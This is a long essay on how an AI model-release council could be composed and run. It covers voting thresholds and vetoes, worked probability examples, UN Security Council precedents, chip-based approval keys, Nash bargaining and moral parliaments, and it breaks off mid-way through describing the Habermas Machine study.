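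The Board's power is narrow. Its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts bind Meta. Meta must also respond publicly to the Board's wider policy recommendations, but it may reject them. According to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), by Board members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That percentage is the Board's own count, and it could include recommendations that Meta adopted only in small part. It also doesn't show how many of the changes Meta would have made anyway.

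The Board's best-known case was the suspension of Donald Trump's account. Tech Policy Press' *Taking Stock of Facebook vs Trump* says the Board found that Trump had used his position to support the people who attacked the US Capitol, but objected to the suspension because it had no end date and wasn't based on any standard. The Board refused to write Facebook's rules itself and gave the company six months to sort out its policies and make a final decision. A release council could likewise return a model to a developer that hadn't said what level of risk it would accept, though the case shows that a binding council may still leave the final decision to the company.

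Yoshino and Lemos advise AI developers that overseers should be independent and representative, and should come from many regions and cultures. The overseers should apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as international human rights law, and publish their decisions and reasons along with the company's responses. To secure this, Yoshino and Lemos want at least irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. Staggering the terms prevents any single round of appointments from changing the majority.

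They measured Anthropic's Trust against this standard and praised it as innovative, but objected to its secret governing agreement, one-year terms and shareholder override. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, another Board member, Suzanne Nossel, found the constitution heartening and earnest but also "deeply alarming", and more about "vibes" than rights. According to Yoshino and Lemos, she objects that nothing enforces it and that it recognises no rights for Claude's users. A council that had to apply such a text would need firmer standards, or its members would fill the gaps with their own opinions.

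The Board's members have an interest in recommending bodies like their own, though they call the Board a work in progress and "far from perfect". A larger problem is that they want overseers to control their own membership, which keeps the company out, but also to be representative. A body that picks its own members isn't accountable to the people it is supposed to represent. Geographical variety helps only a little, because a law professor from Kenya brings knowledge that an all-American council lacks, but Kenyan hospitals didn't choose the professor and can't replace them.

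So the Board is better evidence for independence than for inclusion. It shows that a company can set up a council, give up control over its budget and later appointments, and accept rulings the company dislikes. We don't know whether Meta would have accepted a ruling that cost it billions, since a ruling on a single post rarely costs it anything.

### Evidence that would settle it

A trial could test the factual part of the dispute over who appoints the council. Researchers could give the same file on an already released model to several councils, some chosen by the developer, some by outside nominators and some by lot. If all of them reached similar verdicts and attached similar conditions, the method of appointment would matter less than its critics think. If the developer's councils approved models much more often, that would be strong evidence of the selection effect. The researchers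 would need many councils, because any two groups of twelve may disagree by chance, and they would have to hide from the members what happened after the release.

A second test would check the seating plans a year after a release. An independent body could record who was harmed and who benefited, then compare them with the groups on the original list. If maintainers had spent months on repairs while a trade association with a seat had lost nothing, the founders would have to explain the difference or change the plan.

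Researchers could also test whether delegates represent their groups. They could give a random sample of maintainers the same evidence as their delegate and compare the sample's verdict with the delegate's vote. A delegate who often voted against the group's informed view might have good reasons, but should explain them to the group.

None of these tests can settle how to weigh a small risk to everyone against a large risk to a few hospitals. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about this, and they will want the council's seats allocated differently.

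## How votes and vetoes change what gets released

Two councils with the same members and the same evidence can reach opposite decisions because they count votes differently. A council can mistakenly release a dangerous system or block a safe one. If the membership stays the same, requiring more votes for release makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, and requiring fewer does the opposite.

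### Nine members

Suppose nine members judge a system independently. Each votes to block a dangerous system with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.2. If *q* is the probability that one member votes to block, the chance that at least *m* of *n* members do so is

P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *q*ʲ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up for every *j* from *m* to *n*.

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. The same binomial formula gives the chance of *m* or more heads in *n* tosses of a weighted coin.

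| Votes needed to block | Dangerous system released | Safe system blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 86.6% |

In the last row, every member has a veto. This blocks almost every dangerous system, but a safe system also needs all nine members to approve it, which happens only 13.4% of the time (0.8⁹).

The first row is ordinary majority rule. A famous argument for it comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, and almost certain to be right if the group is large enough. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) sets out his two assumptions: each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another. In the example, one member catches 70% of dangerous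 systems, a council of nine voting by majority catches 90%, and a council of 25 catches 98%.

Under the theorem, a larger council does worse when its members are wrong more often than right. If each member spotted only 40% of dangerous systems, a council of nine deciding by majority would release 73% of them.

### The cost of each mistake

Condorcet's theorem doesn't account for the possibility that one mistake may be far worse than the other. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how many votes a committee should require for approval when the two mistakes aren't equally bad. They were writing about investment projects, but their method fits a release council.

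The answer depends on a single ratio:

*R* = (share of systems that are dangerous × cost of releasing one) ÷ (share that are safe × cost of blocking one).

Suppose the council needs five votes to block and considers lowering that to four. The change affects only cases in which exactly four members vote to block. Each vote to block multiplies the odds of danger by 3.5 (0.7 ÷ 0.2), and each vote to approve multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3 ÷ 0.8). Four votes to block and five to approve therefore multiply the odds by about 1.11. The council should block on four votes if *R* × 1.11 is greater than 1, that is, if *R* is above 0.90.

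The same calculation for the other rows gives these ranges:

| *R* | Best number of votes to block |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.90 to 8.4 | 4 |
| 8.4 to 78 | 3 |
| 78 to 731 | 2 |
| 731 to about 6,800 | 1 |

Above 6,800, the council should refuse even a system that all nine members approve, so the council would serve no purpose and a ban would be cheaper.

The earlier example of delay used invented figures in which one system in a hundred is dangerous, releasing a dangerous system costs $1 trillion and blocking a safe one costs $50 billion. With these figures, *R* is about 0.2, so majority rule is best. If the disaster would cost $50 trillion, *R* rises to about 10 and three votes should be enough to block. With that rule, the average loss per system is about $15 billion, compared with $50 billion under majority rule. People who agree about how reliable the members are may therefore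 still disagree about the voting rule because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

Sah and Stiglitz count votes to approve, so a rule that lets any three of nine members block a release is the same as one that requires seven approvals. They show that a committee should require more approvals when more of the projects it sees are bad. A larger committee should also require more, but the number should rise by less than the number of new members. If members are equally prone to approving bad projects and rejecting good ones, the committee should add about one required approval for every two new members, and the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as members become better judges. A council that acquired much better safety tests could thus relax a strict rule without releasing dangerous systems more often.

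They also compare committees with sequential reviews. In what they call a hierarchy, a project moves up a chain of offices, each of which must approve it. This gives the same result as a unanimous vote, but later offices spend no time on projects that an earlier one has rejected. The process takes longer, though, because the offices can't work at the same time.

The opposite is a *polyarchy*, in which approval from any one office is enough. If a developer could apply to nine regulators in turn, each as good as a member of the council above, at least one would approve a dangerous system 96% of the time. Yet Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, thought that the conditions favoring polyarchies were the more plausible ones. Their view is easier to accept for ordinary investments, where a bad project usually costs its backers their money, than for a system that could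 harm millions of people who never invested in it.

### When members make the same mistake

The tiny percentages in the first table depend on members' votes being independent, which a real council would struggle to achieve. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that their votes can still go wrong together because they have common causes. Members may read the same misleading evidence, use the same method, share the same assumptions or sit in a hot, noisy room that impairs everyone's judgement.

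Suppose all nine members rely on the developer's safety report, and the report misses the danger one time in ten. When it does, members treat the dangerous system like a safe one, so each votes to block it with probability 0.2. If three votes can block, the council now releases 7.8% of dangerous systems instead of 0.4%. Giving every member a veto lowers that to 1.3%, but this is still almost 700 times the 0.002% released under the same rule without the shared error. Adding members to a council that decides by majority would bring its rate down towards 10% but no lower, because even a very large council would release a dangerous system when the report missed the danger.

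Shared bias can do as much damage as shared evidence. If a developer chose nine optimists who each spotted a dangerous system only half the time, majority rule would release half of the dangerous systems. If all nine members always voted alike, every rule in the table would release 30% of dangerous systems and block 20% of safe ones, the same as one member deciding alone.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that members' errors are independent and that each member is more likely to be right than wrong. These assumptions can conflict. For any given safety report, members' remaining errors may well be independent, but if the report is misleading, members who trust it are probably more likely to be wrong than right. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It accepts that larger groups often judge better but rejects the idea that a very large one is infallible.

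A council could give different members reports from different evaluators and have everyone record a provisional vote before discussion. These steps would probably do more to catch dangerous systems than adding a few more members who read the same file.

### When members want different things

Condorcet, Sah and Stiglitz assume that members share a goal and disagree because some are mistaken. Members of a release council may also disagree because they have different interests, as a hospital and a security company might.

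In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that a collective decision can burden a person in two ways. The person may lose the vote and be harmed by what the others do. This harm shrinks as the rule requires more people to agree, and disappears under unanimity. But reaching agreement takes time and effort, which climb steeply near unanimity because each person can hold out for a concession. The best rule minimizes the two burdens combined.

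Their theory suggests that a council should use different rules for different decisions. Five approvals out of nine may be enough for a staged release, which the council can end if something goes wrong, but publishing the weights is irreversible and could justify requiring eight or nine. The theory is less convincing about refusals. Requiring unanimity protects people from a release they oppose, but it also lets a single member block a model that a hospital urgently needs to repair its software.

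In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis examined how vetoes affect the chance of changing an existing policy. Suppose every new model must wait 90 days before public release, and a council is considering a shorter delay. One member prefers 20 days and another prefers 60, and each would accept any delay closer to their preference than 90 days is. The first would accept anything below 90 days, and the second anything between 30 and 90. If both have a veto, they can still agree on any delay between 30 and 90 days.

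Giving a veto to a third member who wants a 40-day delay changes nothing, because that member accepts every delay the first two can agree on. A member who wants 85 days would accept only delays between 80 and 90, and one who wants 100 would reject every reduction. The number of vetoes therefore matters less than how far apart their holders' preferences are. Hospitals and water companies with nearly the same needs could each have a veto without causing much more deadlock, while one member with unusual aims could block all change.

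A veto protects the default outcome, which could be a ban, as in MIRI's draft treaty, or impunity for a country building bombs, as Baruch feared. If any member of a release council can block any decision, a dangerous system will be hard to approve, but if the council approves one by mistake, a single member can also block its withdrawal. The council should therefore set separate rules for release and withdrawal.

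### When one person is enough

Without a council, the opposite problem can arise. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each take the same risky step. All of them want to do good, but each misjudges the consequences a little. The most optimistic one acts, and the caution of the others makes no difference. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

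1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives an example in which a step is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error people make in judging its value. One person would take the step about 16% of the time, but if any of five people can take it, the chance that somebody does is 58%. The paper also cites the release of wild rabbits in Australia, which many people could have done in the mid-nineteenth century. The landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland. Developers that can each publish the weights of a similar model are in much the same position, which is a good argument for requiring approval before release.

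If any member can veto a release, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their formula, used in the first table, shows that with *p* = 0.2 and *N* = 9, at least one member blocks a safe system 86.6% of the time.

One suggested remedy is a majority vote, because a single extreme estimate then has little influence. Another is for anyone who could act alone to consider why nobody else has acted, and to go ahead only if the case looks much stronger than usual. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise objects that people wrongly assume the unilateralist's curse applies to agents in general.

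The adjustment is just as useful for a member with a veto. In the nine-member example, one vote to block and eight to approve multiply the odds of danger by about 0.0014. If one system in a hundred was dangerous beforehand, the chance that this one is dangerous after such a vote is about one in 72,000. A member with the same evidence and goals as the others should rarely use a veto against all of them. A member who knows something the others don't should tell them first, and might reasonably use the veto if secrecy rules forbid sharing the information.

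Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to object to such deference. Successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. Even so, the objection is a good reason to let outvoted council members publish their dissent, which preserves much of what made Ellsberg useful without letting one member decide every release.

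### Different kinds of veto

A council can limit a veto in several ways. The table applies some of them to the same nine members, still assuming independent judgement.

| Rule | Dangerous system released | Safe system blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can veto | 0.002% | 86.6% |
| One named member can veto; otherwise five votes block | 5.8% | 20.8% |
| Three blocs of three members; any bloc can veto by two votes | 1.0% | 28.1% |
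| Any member can veto, but only if a tester confirms a named harm | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| Any member can veto for 90 days; then five votes block | 9.9% | 2.0%, though 86.6% face a veto first |
| Any member can veto, but seven approvals override it | 0.4% | 26.2% |

A veto for one named member does worse than a plain rule of four votes to block, which releases fewer dangerous systems (2.5%) and blocks fewer safe ones (8.6%). The bloc veto also does worse on both counts than a plain rule of three votes. If members are equally good judges with the same goals, a special veto wastes information by giving some votes more weight for no reason.

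Real blocs may differ in what they know or stand to lose, which can justify giving one of them a veto. A bloc of hospital representatives might recognise a danger that six software experts would miss. It might also deserve protection from a majority that would gain from the release while patients bore the risk. A veto for a bloc is usually safer than one for a single delegate, because a developer or government would have to win over more than one person to control the veto.

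Sah and Stiglitz show that splitting a committee into two subcommittees, both of which must approve, can always do at least as well as a single vote if the designers choose the sizes and thresholds perfectly. But they suggest that simple committees may cope better when circumstances change. This is a reason to be careful with elaborate rules for a release council, which will have to judge systems unlike any its designers had seen.

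The fourth row supposes that the tester confirms a named harm in 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly does so in 5% of safe ones. Members can no longer veto a system because they dislike the developer, so the council blocks far fewer safe ones. But it releases the 10% of dangerous systems that the tester misses, along with any whose danger isn't on the list. The council would still need ordinary votes for new kinds of harm.

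An expiring veto gives council members time to learn more. If they learn nothing during the 90 days, the outcome is the same as under majority rule, only later. The veto is most useful when a specific test could settle the disagreement before the deadline.

The last row has the same figures as a plain rule of three votes to block, because a release can get seven approvals only if two or fewer members oppose it. The arrangement still changes how members behave, because someone must veto the release openly and the others must decide whether their case is strong enough to override the veto. The US Congress can similarly override a president's veto with two thirds of the votes in each house.

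### The UN Security Council

The UN Security Council has the best-known permanent veto. Under the UN Charter, the council needs nine votes from its 15 members to decide anything except procedure, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block a decision by voting no. The great powers insisted on this veto in 1945 as a condition of joining. An AI council that needed the United States and China as members would probably face the same demand.

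Permanent members of the UN Security Council have used the veto for different purposes. Bostrom and colleagues note that the Soviet Union often used it in the early years to keep countries out of the UN, that the United States has used it to block criticism of Israel, and that Russia and China have used it to block resolutions on Syria. The United States defended a veto in 2011 by arguing that a resolution against Israeli settlements would hinder peace talks. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a reason is sincere or covers a national interest. A member of a release council could similarly cite safety to hold back a rival country's model.

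The early dispute over membership ended with a bargain in December 1955, when the UN admitted 16 countries at once, some friendly to Moscow and others to the West. Two governments on a release council could make a similar deal, each agreeing not to veto a model the other wants. Both models could then be released even if both were dangerous.

Other UN members have found only partial ways around the Security Council veto. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, so it wasn't there to veto support for South Korea against the North's invasion. Later that year the General Assembly, where every country has a vote, adopted a procedure for taking up a crisis when a veto blocks the Council. It used this procedure in 2022 after Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. In the Assembly, 141 countries voted to condemn the invasion, but they could not order Russia to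 withdraw.

Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. The debate makes a veto more embarrassing but doesn't overturn it. The rule doesn't cover threatened vetoes, which can persuade other countries not to put a proposal to a vote.

The UN Security Council veto is also very hard to remove, because each permanent member can block an amendment to the Charter. The same five seats have had it since 1945. A release council's founders could give its vetoes an expiry date, so that keeping them would require a new agreement. Powerful members would probably resist an expiry date, but they would accept one more easily at the start than after years of relying on the veto.

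### Approval keys in chips

A treaty veto works only if governments obey it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a way to build an approval requirement into the chips that train and run AI. Each chip would carry a secure processor that enforces rules on what the chip may compute. Changing those rules would require digital signatures from designated key holders, most likely major states or groups of states. The technology is still a proposal, and countries that distrust each other would first have to agree on a secure design and inspect its production.

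In the basic design, every key holder must sign an update, so each has a veto. Smaller states could share one key and act as a single approver. The alternative is *k of n* approval, in which an update needs *k* votes out of *n*. If an update needs seven of nine votes, it takes three countries with one vote each to block it. Countries could also have different numbers of votes, and one with three would have a veto by itself.

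Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block changes by itself. Otherwise the other states could agree on rules that slow down the chips or models it relies on. Aarne and Petrie also see a benefit in letting a supermajority overrule a single state, since this could prevent power from becoming too concentrated. States might accept this if they didn't know which of them would later be in the minority.

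The key holders approve rules for chips, not individual models. Under the unanimous design, any key holder can refuse a stricter rule, so the most risk-tolerant state sets the level of caution. If the existing rules allowed it, a developer could train a model that eight out of nine governments considered reckless. The same veto would favour caution if the chips started with a ban on large training runs and the key holders had to approve exceptions.

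Updates would expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep using old rules. If the key holders failed to agree on a replacement by then, the chips would lock down. One state could exploit this by refusing to sign until it got what it wanted. The worst case is a state that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips, because it could then disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

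Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal is to let a majority of key holders extend the current rules. If one of three key holders rejects a new update, the other two can sign an extension, and all the chips carry on as before. But two of the three could also refuse to extend and make demands of the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which version they were running, though a government might claim that some had gone missing.

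Another fallback is a baseline set of rules that takes over when an update expires. It would always allow small computations, and perhaps models that the key holders had already approved, so a deadlock wouldn't shut down hospitals or banks. Aarne and Petrie compare it with a bill of rights. They think it would make *k* of *n* approval easier to accept but would be hard to support with early versions of the technology. Major states might also refuse an arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

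They also consider keeping the veto and letting chips for AI research lock down unless all the key holders agree. They argue that such research could endanger everyone and so needs the consent of all the major parties. This rule would be severe, but it would be more practical if chips that only run finished models could fall back on the baseline.

### A veto over military uses of AI research

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving institutions such as universities a veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research for military purposes and abusive surveillance. They argue that ethics reviews fail because nobody involved has both the duty and the power to stop a project. An institution that shows restraint loses money to less careful ones, and a well-documented review can substitute for changing the decision.

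The sample committee has three researchers, two experts on ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. It may act only on harms named in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Researchers can appeal, and the committee reviews each veto every year. These limits address much of the concern about arbitrary refusals.

However, the veto takes five votes out of eight, so it is a majority decision by the committee. If its members judged as well as the nine in the first example, they would let through 19% of dangerous projects and block 1% of safe ones. Sahoo and colleagues also write that affected communities should directly hold the veto, yet the two community representatives can't block anything without three other votes. Giving them a separate bloc veto would match that aim better, though it would also block more safe projects.

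The default rule weakens the committee further. When a university receives a military grant, the committee has 30 days to decide, and if it doesn't, the university may accept the money. A four-to-four tie therefore counts as permission, and an administrator who wanted the grant would only have to delay a meeting or keep one member away. This rule is a strange choice, since the proposal's main criticism is that nobody can stop a harmful project.

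In the paper's mathematical model, a veto greatly reduces harm, but the model assumes this result. Without a veto, responsibility is spread over a chain of people and competition discourages restraint. With the paper's default settings, six people in the chain and a full ethics review, harm falls by only about 2%. With a veto, the model sets responsibility to its maximum and restraint to whatever level the user chooses, so choosing 90% reduces harm by 90%. The model can't show whether a real committee would achieve that.

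A more realistic estimate would include the ways a committee can fail. Suppose a committee learns of 80% of dangerous projects and votes to block 81% of those, and the university obeys 90% of those votes. The committee would stop about 58% of all dangerous projects. That would still be a large improvement, but the actual figure depends on facts about real committees that the model leaves out.

The historical precedents offer better support. American review boards can stop a study on human subjects before it begins, and Sahoo and colleagues credit them with preventing abuses like the Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. But these boards consider risks to a study's participants and have no authority over harm to others once researchers publish. The nuclear example is weaker. Sahoo and colleagues praise the automatic consequences of breaking the Non-Proliferation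 Treaty, but sanctions need a Security Council vote, and the researchers concede that countries with a veto there can shield themselves and their allies.

Sahoo and colleagues call for studies of real veto decisions and what later happens to the research. Funders could introduce veto committees at some universities before others, then compare which military projects each group of universities accepted, which projects researchers moved elsewhere, and how often a deadline passed without a vote.

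## How a divided council can reach a decision

A council can reach a decision by vote even if nobody changes their mind. Members can often narrow their differences before the vote, but the method has to suit what they disagree about. For example, if they really disagree about money, another month of safety tests won't bring them closer.

### Facts, forecasts, values and interests

Take the flaw-finding model again, which the council can release to everyone now or give only to vetted defenders for the first 90 days.

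If two members disagree about a fact, such as whether the model can break into the scanners that many hospitals use, they can settle it with a joint test. They should agree beforehand on which scanner to attack, how long the model gets and what each result would mean for their votes, so that neither can blame the test if they dislike the result.

Council members may also disagree about a forecast. Suppose one member puts the chance that attackers use the model to shut down a certain hospital within 90 days at 2%, and another puts it at 20%. In structured forecasting, both write down their estimates privately, break them into parts and explain them before anyone revises. If both see a 50% chance that attackers find a usable flaw, the first member might multiply this by a 20% chance that the hospital hasn't repaired it and a 20% chance that the attack causes a shutdown, which gives 2%. The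 second might use 80% and 50%, which gives 20%. Most of the gap comes from their disagreement about how quickly hospitals install repairs, which a survey of hospitals could measure within days.

Members who accept the same estimates can still have different values. One may think that faster repairs for thousands of companies justify a small risk to patients, while another thinks nobody may impose that risk on patients who never agreed to it. Deliberation might help where more tests won't, because people sometimes discover that a principle they defend has consequences they reject. For example, the second member may hesitate on learning that delay also leaves some hospitals exposed for longer.

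Finally, members may understand each other and still want different things, in which case they need to bargain. The developer loses revenue every day it can't sell the model, while hospitals gain time to patch their systems.

People often present a conflict over interests as a dispute about facts, because "we need more evidence" sounds better than "this would cost us money". The chair can ask each member privately what evidence would change their vote. If a member can't name any, the disagreement is probably about values or interests.

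### How a mediator runs a session

A mediator helps the members reach an agreement but has no vote. In *caucus mediation*, the mediator meets each of them privately before proposing something that all of them might accept. A session on the flaw-finding model could go like this:

1. The mediator asks each member which outcome they want, why, and what they could live with. The hospital delegate might say in private that 60 days would be enough, having demanded 180 in public.
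2. The mediator sorts the disagreements and sends any factual ones to the testers.
3. The mediator drafts a decision without revealing who asked for what.
4. Members criticise the draft in private, and the mediator revises it.
5. The members meet, discuss the revised text and vote.

The text can state where members disagree. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay on AI mediators, treats "we agree on this point but disagree on that one" as a statement of common ground, because it gives the next meeting an agenda. For example, the council might agree that defenders should get the model first and disagree only about how long their early access should last.

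Private meetings make it easier to be candid, because nobody has to back down in front of an opponent. But members who never argue face to face have less chance to build the trust they will need when they decide on the next model.

### Dissents, conditions, deadlines and appeals

A written dissent lets outvoted members record their reasons without stopping the decision. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a procedure that uses written dissents in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Independent experts would draft a yearly report, and a council of 40 states would approve it. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' text would take two thirds of the council, or 27 states. The experts would report every credible position instead of arguing until they agreed on one. Morse and colleagues preferred consensus but didn't require it, because they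 thought the subject moved too fast to delay a yearly report until everyone agreed.

Footnotes that record dissent work well in a report because readers can weigh both views. A decision to release a system is harder to split. A dissent won't protect a hospital from an attack next week, but the council can use it to decide what to watch for, and it makes the case easier to reopen if the dissenter turns out to be right.

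Conditions can help a divided council agree. If the danger depends on something the developer can fix, the council can approve the release on condition that the developer fixes it, instead of refusing. Conditions can also let members agree on a decision while they still disagree about a forecast. Suppose the council approves the model on condition that the developer restricts it to vetted users again if attackers use it against three hospitals. A member who thinks this will never happen gives up almost nothing by agreeing, and one who expects it gets some protection. This condition doesn't work if the developer has published the weights, because the developer can no longer control who uses the model.

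A deadline limits debate, but it favors members who prefer the default, the outcome that applies if the council hasn't decided in time. They can get it by asking for another study and letting the deadline pass.

Appeals can correct mistakes, but they add delay. A council could limit them to new evidence or a breach of its own procedure, and have a separate panel hear them. It would also have to decide whether an appeal suspends the release. Suspending it lets an opponent appeal just to gain time, but otherwise the developer may do something irreversible before the panel meets. A sensible compromise would be to suspend irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights, and let a staged release continue.

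### Bargaining over a release

Suppose a developer and a public-interest bloc must both agree on what happens to a model, and the model stays blocked if they don't. Each side scores four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Developer's score | Bloc's score | Developer's gain over a block | Bloc's gain over a block | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | 2 | 10 | −3 | The bloc refuses |
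| Vetted users only for 90 days | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Vetted users only for 180 days | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Block | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed that two parties choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains, where each party's gain is measured from what it would get without an agreement. Here, the outcome without an agreement is vetted access for 90 days.

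The mathematician John Nash showed that this product rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The parties shouldn't settle on an outcome if another is better for both. If their situations are exactly alike, they should gain equally. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the result. Neither should changing the units either side uses to score the options. Multiplying all the developer's scores by ten, for instance, multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order the same, so the council doesn't have to decide whether one point for the developer is worth as much as one point for the bloc.

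Nash also allowed the parties to choose by lottery. The best agreement then gives the 90-day restriction a five-in-six chance and the 180-day restriction a one-in-six chance, for a product of about 14.1. A council is unlikely to decide hospital security by lottery, but if the scores change evenly with the length of the restriction, a fixed period of 105 days is worth as much to each side as the lottery. So 90 days is the best of the four listed outcomes, but slightly worse than the best possible deal.

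If only the default changes, so that the developer may release the model when there is no agreement, the developer gets 10 points without conceding anything. It would lose 3 points by accepting 90 days and 6 by accepting 180, so it has no reason to accept either. It releases the model to everyone, and the bloc gets 2 points instead of 7.

The default outcome can therefore matter more than the number of seats each side has. Three more delegates wouldn't help the bloc as long as any restriction needed the developer's consent. They would help if the council could impose a restriction by vote, but if the bloc still fell one vote short, the default outcome would stand.

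This also applies to review periods. De Mooy's rule, under which a developer may release its model when the government's time runs out, gives the developer more bargaining power as the deadline approaches, unless officials can legally extend the review. A rule that requires approval gives more bargaining power to whoever wants the model blocked. The founders could also choose a default between release and blocking. If the default were 90 days of vetted access, no other outcome in the table would be preferred by both sides, so the default would stand.

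### What the scores assume

Nash's scores represent how a party would choose between gambles. The developer's score of 7 for 90 days of vetted access means that it would be equally content with that outcome or with a 70% chance of full release and a 30% chance of a block. Few council members could state their preferences so precisely.

Nash also assumed that both sides are rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences, but real parties can bluff about what they prefer. If the bloc claimed that blocking the model was worth 6 to it instead of 5, the products would become 7 for the 90-day restriction and 8 for the 180-day one, and the bloc would get the longer delay. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate how content it would be without the model. In experiments, Nash's solution was the most common agreement, but many people settled on something simpler.

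Nash's first paper also assumed that neither side could affect the other without the other's consent. That may not hold if a developer can move abroad or a bloc can sue. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases where threats matter. A believable threat changes the bargain because it changes what each side expects to get if talks fail.

The scores also don't directly include anyone without a seat on the council. The bloc's scores are supposed to cover the public's interests, but if its delegates underestimate the danger to hospitals, the rule will produce a fair compromise based on inaccurate scores.

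### A parliament of ethical views

Bargaining works better for conflicts of interest than for conflicts of principle. A member who thinks it wrong to endanger patients without their consent may not care what the developer offers in return. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a way to compromise between ethical views, which Bostrom (2009) had sketched as "a kind of metaphor". The method is meant for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but a council could adapt it.

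A person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a *moral parliament* in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible they find it. A theory that seems 60% likely to be right gets 60 delegates out of 100. The delegates bargain and then vote. They expect the winner to be drawn by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so a large group can't ignore a small one.

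Newberry and Ord illustrate this with a diner who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. On the theory she finds most plausible, at 40%, only human welfare counts and the pie is the best choice. The linguine is the dish most likely to be morally permissible, at 50%. They expect a parliament representing her theories to choose the curry, because it isn't seriously wrong on any of them.

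The same approach could work on the flaw-finding model. Suppose 60 delegates score the outcomes as the developer did and 40 score them as the bloc did. Under majority rule, the 60 would get full release. Under the lottery, if everyone voted for their favourite, there would be a 60% chance of full release and a 40% chance of the 180-day restriction. On average, that is worth 7.6 to the larger group and 4.4 to the smaller. If scores change evenly with the delay, a 60-day restriction is worth 8 and about 5.3, so both groups do better by agreeing on it than by leaving the decision to the lottery.

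However, the method relies on deceiving the imaginary delegates, who bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real council members would soon find this out. A council could hold a genuine lottery, but then it would sometimes have to carry out a decision that hardly anyone supported. Without the lottery, the majority would have less reason to compromise.

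A more basic weakness is that a theory has the same number of delegates however much is at stake for it. Suppose ten delegates regard publishing a model's weights as a moral catastrophe, and the other 90 mildly favour it. The ten could win votes by conceding other decisions, but if this is the only question before the parliament, they have nothing to trade. Newberry and Ord accept that bundling decisions together reduces the problem, but a parliament that settled everything at once would be too complicated to guide anyone. A release council also can't know months in advance which models it will review, which limits the decisions it can bundle.

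The council could instead multiply each theory's plausibility by how much is at stake under that theory. This creates the opposite problem, which philosophers call *fanaticism*. A theory that is only 1% plausible but assigns a release a value of minus one million contributes minus 10,000 to the total and outweighs every ordinary consideration. *Accounting for Context* (2026) still lists fanaticism among the key challenges for research on moral uncertainty. The fixed number of delegates protects against it, but only by ignoring how much is at stake under each theory.

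The parliament can also go round in circles, as ordinary majority voting can, so the winner may depend on which vote comes last.

The moral parliament is probably more useful to a council as an exercise than as a voting rule. Members could each divide 100 delegates among the main ethical views and compare the results. A member who gives 30 delegates to a view they usually argue against has a reason to compromise.

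### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI system could do a caucus mediator's drafting. The system, built at Google DeepMind, was named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree.

Groups of about five people discussed British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes.

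1. Each participant wrote a short opinion in private.
2. One language model wrote many possible group statements. A second predicted how each participant would rank them, and a simulated election picked the best ones.
3. The participants ranked these statements themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
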